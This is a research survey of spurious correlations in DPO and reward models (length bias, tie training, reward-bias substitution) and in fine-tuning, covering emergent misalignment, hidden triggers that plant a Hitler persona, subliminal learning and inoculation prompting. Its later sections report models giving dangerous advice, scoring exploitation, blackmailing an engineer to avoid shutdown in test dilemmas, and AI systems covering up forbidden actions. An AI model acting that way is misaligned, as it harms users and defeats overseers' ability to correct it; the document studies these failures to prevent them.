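Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculated how much weight DPO gives to a shared feature when an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Their formula assumes that differences between scores stay small. In the simplest case, there is one core feature, quality, and one shared feature, length. The winner's quality minus the loser's is either +1 or −1, and so is the difference in length. With β = 1, the weights settle at

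- quality: 2 × (q − k × s) / (1 − k²)
- length: 2 × (s − k × q) / (1 − k²)

Here q is the average difference in quality, s is the average difference in length, and k is the average product of the two differences. The table shows the formula's results for three made-up datasets.

| Better answer wins | Longer answer wins | Better answer is longer | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
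| 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 55% | 75% | 0.40 | 0 |

According to the formula, the model can come to rely on a shared feature for two reasons. The first is that the feature's mean differs between winning and losing answers. If winners are longer on average, length gets a positive weight even when it is unrelated to quality. The second is that the shared feature is correlated with the core feature. If longer answers are usually better but win only half the time, the model learns to penalise length, because these answers win less often than their quality would predict.

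The two effects cancel when longer answers win exactly as often as their quality predicts. More generally, they cancel if annotators respond only to core features and choose with exactly the probabilities in the logistic formula. Enough data would then remove the reliance on length. Moya and colleagues' theorem allows for such exceptions, but there is little reason to expect real annotators to fit the formula so exactly.

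Outside these exceptions, collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the weights depend on averages, and more data only makes the estimates of those averages more precise. Moya and colleagues divide the loss in performance on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n comparisons, and an error from the changed pattern, which stays the same however large n becomes. In a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, they describe testing a small neural network whose accuracy was about 25% when the shared features pointed to the wrong answer, whether it had trained on 2,000 comparisons or 128,000.

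### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the shared feature. A developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and trains on it like any other comparison. If the model scores the longer answer higher by a margin m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

½ × [log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)]

This is lowest when m is zero, so training makes the model indifferent between the two answers. The gradient is

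(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

where d is the difference in the shared feature. For example, a model with a margin of 2 expects the longer answer to win 88% of the time. A label that confirms this pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.12, and a label that contradicts it pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.88. The average push is downwards, with a strength of 0.38. The weight on quality isn't affected directly, because the two answers are equally good.

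Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, by having it choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were irrelevant, but they almost perfectly matched quality in training.

| Training data | Same pattern | Pattern removed | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
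| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in shared features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in shared features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained on ties saw more data, but this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, but the pairs with strong differences helped more when the pattern was reversed.

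*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) described a way to choose the most useful ties. The developer first trains a model on ordinary comparisons, then selects the ties it gives the largest margins, ignoring the sign. If the differences in shared features follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 is about 76 times as useful as one with a margin of 0.2. With 500 ties and the pattern reversed, accuracy on a hotel task was 92.1% for selected ties and 74.6% for random ones. On a task where the shared feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones.

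The researchers built these ties themselves, so they knew the answers were equally or almost equally good. In natural data, a real difference in quality also produces a large margin, so the selection rule could pick pairs that aren't tied.

Commenters on the post raised a related objection. If annotators choose whatever looks good at a glance, their errors favour the shared feature, and the developer needs a more careful judge to find pairs of equally good responses. The researchers agreed that training on ties can't make a model better than that judge. It can still reduce the model's reliance on superficial appeal and on other features that differ within the pairs, including features nobody has noticed.

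Labelling two nearly equal answers at random avoids systematically favouring the longer one. A developer could instead ask the careful judge which is slightly better, but the paper advises against this because shared features are especially likely to sway such close decisions, and the resulting labels could strengthen reliance on those features.

### Editing answers and separating features

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome. A language model names the core features of a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one feature at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

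An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Crome therefore adds ties by attaching pairs of answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is a good answer. The reward model trains on the ordinary loss for the original and edited comparisons plus the tie loss for these mismatched pairs.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs, and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the improvement came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than the earlier method in three of six comparisons. In another test, which reworded or reformatted answers without changing their meaning, it did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

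A reward model trained on the mismatched ties could learn to ignore length only when an answer has nothing to do with the question, and still reward it otherwise. The second test suggests that Crome's benefit extends beyond those cases, but it doesn't show how much the model still relies on length.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor is trained to predict annotators' choices from the other part, and training removes whatever information in that part makes this possible. The researchers report that the resulting rewards are less sensitive to length and sycophancy. However, if length helps predict annotators' choices, this removal could push information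 about length into the part that determines the reward. The procedure also limits how much information the rewarded part can hold, but this limit doesn't distinguish length from quality.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, differences between annotators can reveal the core features without anyone naming the shared ones. The assumptions include that every annotator responds to all the core features and that no shared feature influences every annotator. If every annotator likes longer answers, their choices alone can't show, even in principle, whether length is part of quality.

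### When a length penalty causes overconfidence

Correcting a reward for one feature can make a model exploit another, much as balancing pictures by background made classifiers rely more on other objects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token, with four copies at each of three penalty strengths.

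| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Confidence probably rose partly because expressing doubt takes extra words. But it rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so overconfidence may not explain the lost accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out a fact. The experiment used one small model and one reward model.

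A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But they found no significant change in sycophancy in the penalty experiment.

They also retested a published correction that adjusts scores for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of questions. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of those four, the new correlation was stronger than the original. When they used corrected scores to select the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

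### Testing a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof constructs four cases with the same test set, reward model and correction but different starting language models. The correction succeeds in one case and has a different side effect or failure in each of the others. The test can't distinguish these cases because the language model later writes new answers, which may differ from those in the set.

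Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published corrections for reward models and DPO. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two that they retested. Another 12 improved the quality of the trained model's answers, but their developers did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. The developers of the remaining 13 did not measure quality after optimisation. The evidence on these last 25 is too incomplete to show whether they failed.

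Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks:

1. Use the corrected reward to train a language model briefly, or to select the best of several answers, and measure the true quality of the results.
2. Measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how the correction changes the overall scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect in RLHF as halving β.
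4. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and check whether the result changes when all scores for the same question shift by a constant.

The first check needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses. Such a measure is easier to find for trivia or mathematics than for advice, where the judge may also prefer long or agreeable answers. The second check covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure, so a correction for length could pass it even if the correction made the model rely more on layout.

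## Shared traits in examples used to fine-tune language models

Developers also fine-tune language models on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. Unlike a reward model, which learns only to score answers, a model trained on demonstrations learns to write them. It can pick up any trait that the answers share, such as their language, tone or apparent intentions, and show that trait when answering quite different questions.

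### Many descriptions fit the same answers

For each demonstration, training minimises

−log p(word 1 | prompt) − log p(word 2 | prompt, word 1) − …

so every word of the answer acts as a label. The words don't determine which general description of the answers the model should adopt. Suppose that 6,000 answers to programming requests all contain a security hole. Each of these descriptions fits them:

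- The model writes insecure code.
- The model does careless work of every kind.
- The model harms users without telling them.

The descriptions lead to different behaviour when somebody asks for medical advice, but the examples contain no such question. A held-out test with more programming requests wouldn't distinguish the descriptions either, so this is another case of underspecification.

Here the shared trait is in the answers, not in the input as it was with the bird pictures. It causes trouble when the model shows it where the developer didn't want it. Features that the prompts share still matter, because the model can learn to show the trait only when those features are present.

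### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code and no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions, which the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. When the researchers reworded these questions to resemble programming tasks, the rate rose to 65%. On 48 other questions chosen in advance, it was 6%.

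One control model was trained on secure code written for the same requests. A second was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second control was trained on identical answers, the insecure code alone can't explain the main model's misalignment.

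The request could matter because it affects how strongly an example of insecure code suggests a malicious assistant. Suppose a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary request with insecure code half of the time, and a helpful one only once in 100 times. Each example of insecure code in reply to an ordinary request then favours "malicious" over "helpful" by 50 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example favours neither. Training doesn't calculate these odds explicitly, but it favours changes that make the answers in the examples more probable.

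The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more misalignment from incorrect advice in several other domains than from insecure code, and slightly more from subtle errors than from obvious ones. Training on harmless answers can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by training it to express popular ones.

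### Overfitting or generalising too widely?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that emergent misalignment comes mostly from excessive training. In each of two runs, they fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, then compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences. The insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned in both runs for only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and in one run for three others.

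The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped training when the model had learned at least 90% of the task but showed no significant misalignment, though a small effect could have gone undetected. They had no intermediate versions of GPT-4o to test, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

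Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, on average after they had learned only 38.6% of the task. Stopping early never prevented misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance. Learning the task and becoming misaligned were hard to separate because bad medical advice is itself close to what the misalignment test measures.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar link in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that topic (p_in) and on another (p_out). Across different models and settings, the two rates roughly followed

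Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Changing the length of training or the weight penalty mostly moved a model along the line. These settings therefore reduced unsafe advice on other topics mainly by weakening what the model had learned on the first one.

The slope β depended on which layers were trained. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If α were −0.8 in both cases, models that gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 50% of the time with early-layer training and 37% with late-layer training. The line gives only rough estimates for new models, since its predictions for models left out of the fit were much less accurate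 for unsafe advice than for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Stopping training early helps when the model learns the task before the broader trait, as it often does with insecure code, but not when it learns both together, as with unsafe advice. Both cases are overfitting in the broad sense, but "generalising too widely" describes them better, even where excessive training is the cause. A model that had memorised its examples would fail on new programming requests, whereas these models do what the examples demonstrate and also do related things in other contexts.

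### Odd generalisations and hidden triggers

Narrow examples can also lead a model to adopt an identity that none of them names. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that each matched a harmless detail of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Only the questions for those 90 answers asked for a particular unusual format. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a question asked for the unusual format, it often answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, such models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time.

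The format had become a trigger, much as a watery background can trigger the answer "waterbird". Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar trigger with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

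Mixing good examples with bad ones can hide the misalignment that the bad ones cause. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when told to write its answers as Python strings, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, and reduced the rate under the same instruction to 0.41%.

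How far a trait spreads also depends on how much the training context differs from the model's usual one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a model to respond under a special prompt, such as one casting it as a competitor, the same way it does by default. They then trained it under that prompt to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Without the first step, this behaviour stayed largely within the special context, with a gap of 34.6 points on their measure of narrowness. Adding the first step reduced the gap to 2.0 points.

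### Subliminal learning

In all of these cases, a careful reader could in principle have noticed the trait in the examples. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also learn a trait that readers cannot see in the examples, and they called this subliminal learning. For instance, they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the sequences, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, in similarly enthusiastic terms.

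Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same or closely related base models, but not when they came from different ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that both models start from weights θ, and that the teacher's trait amounts to a small change δ in them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and δ is

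δ · (JᵀJδ) = ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and this can affect its answers about animals too. If the two models start from unrelated weights, their difference is no longer a small change that represents the trait, and the calculation doesn't apply.

It is less clear how general the effect is. Researchers have reproduced it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. However, the clearest examples came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

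This kind of transfer matters when developers save money by using one model, the teacher, to write another's training data. Removing every mention of the unwanted trait from the data may not prevent the transfer, but choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family should reduce the risk.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues proposed a way to fine-tune a model so that it learns one shared trait of the examples but not another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also used Spanish and capitals in conversations on other subjects. In a second run, they placed the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model almost always answered in English, and often in capitals.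 When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization.

They call this inoculation prompting. Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish answers less surprising, so the model can fit them without much change to its general behaviour. In a simplified model with two weights, the score for answering in Spanish is a general weight plus a second weight that counts only when the instruction is present. The probability of Spanish is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and each Spanish example raises the weights in use by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the general weight starts at −5 and the instruction's weight at 8.

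- **Without the instruction**, p starts at 0.7%, so the push is 0.99. If training continues until the general weight reaches 3, the model will answer in Spanish 95% of the time.
- **With the instruction**, the score starts at 3, so the push is only 0.05. If training continues until the score reaches 5, the two weights share the increase and the general weight only rises to −4. Once the developer removes the instruction, the model will answer in Spanish about 2% of the time.

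The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so their score also starts at −5 and has to rise by 8 to reach 3. If a general weight and one tied to the instruction each rise by 4, the general weight reaches only −1, and the model will use capitals 27% of the time without the instruction. This could explain why inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals, which Tan and colleagues could not account for. They did not see this effect in a smaller Qwen model.

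The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code, exploit flaws in scoring or express unpopular tastes gave far fewer misaligned answers if their training included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and they were then tested without it. They still learned the narrow task. An instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such benefit.

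In another test, the researchers taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction that named Spanish directly, which supports the idea that an instruction works by making the trait expected. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, compared many instructions. Those that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it more afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. This suggests an easy check before training, which is to see whether an instruction brings out the behaviour. However, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions meant to produce harmful advice often didn't, possibly because the model refused to follow them.

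### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model has still learned the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt (a developer's standing instruction to the model) about the security of the model's code could bring misalignment back, even though the prompt contained no malicious instructions.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested this more widely. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt. When given the training instruction, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona. The results varied greatly between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt,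 a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona.

They also retested the control from the original insecure-code experiment, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. The educational requests had therefore acted as an inoculation, with the same weakness. In GPT-4o the effect was very small, at 0.3%.

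*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings a suppressed behaviour back more strongly if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similar wording or meaning did, but the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. Replacing ordinary words with an invented one doesn't prevent the behaviour from returning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a cue about quarantine raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts that negated the inoculation often brought the behaviour back too.

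Some changes to training reduce the risk. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. They then tested it on the usual misalignment questions with the same prompt. Its answers were misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each false answer lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

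This may be why inoculation has done better in practice. Anthropic reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and reasoning. The company has begun using inoculation to train Claude. But the tests behind those figures left out the training prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when the prompt is included.

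*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral or unrelated prompts, or prompts that say the opposite of the inoculation prompt. This gives the model evidence that similar wording alone shouldn't trigger the trait, and that the wanted behaviour doesn't depend on the prompt. However, the developer must be able to tell the two kinds of example apart, which is impossible for a trait nobody has noticed.

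### Examples that include reasons

A model can also adopt a description that is too narrow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an attempt to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gives a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

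They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These answers more often discussed the model's values instead of just ignoring the temptation, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much such data, it fell to about 1%.

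However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Good behaviour in the training examples fits both "act ethically" and "don't take the bait in this kind of story", and the audits suggest the model had learned something closer to the second. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the test less useful for detecting a problem that is still there.

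The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. The assistant never faced a dilemma itself in these conversations, so the model could not have learned only to recognise the test.

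This result also depended on a rewriting step, in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. The test-like answers did not go through this step, so some of the advantage may come from better answers rather than from the different situation.

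In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But these experiments mostly used two older or smaller models, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

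Another team at Anthropic was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is a general assessment, not a controlled experiment, but it concerns newer models than Kutasov and colleagues used in their main experiments.

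Some corrections do work beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether each change helped.
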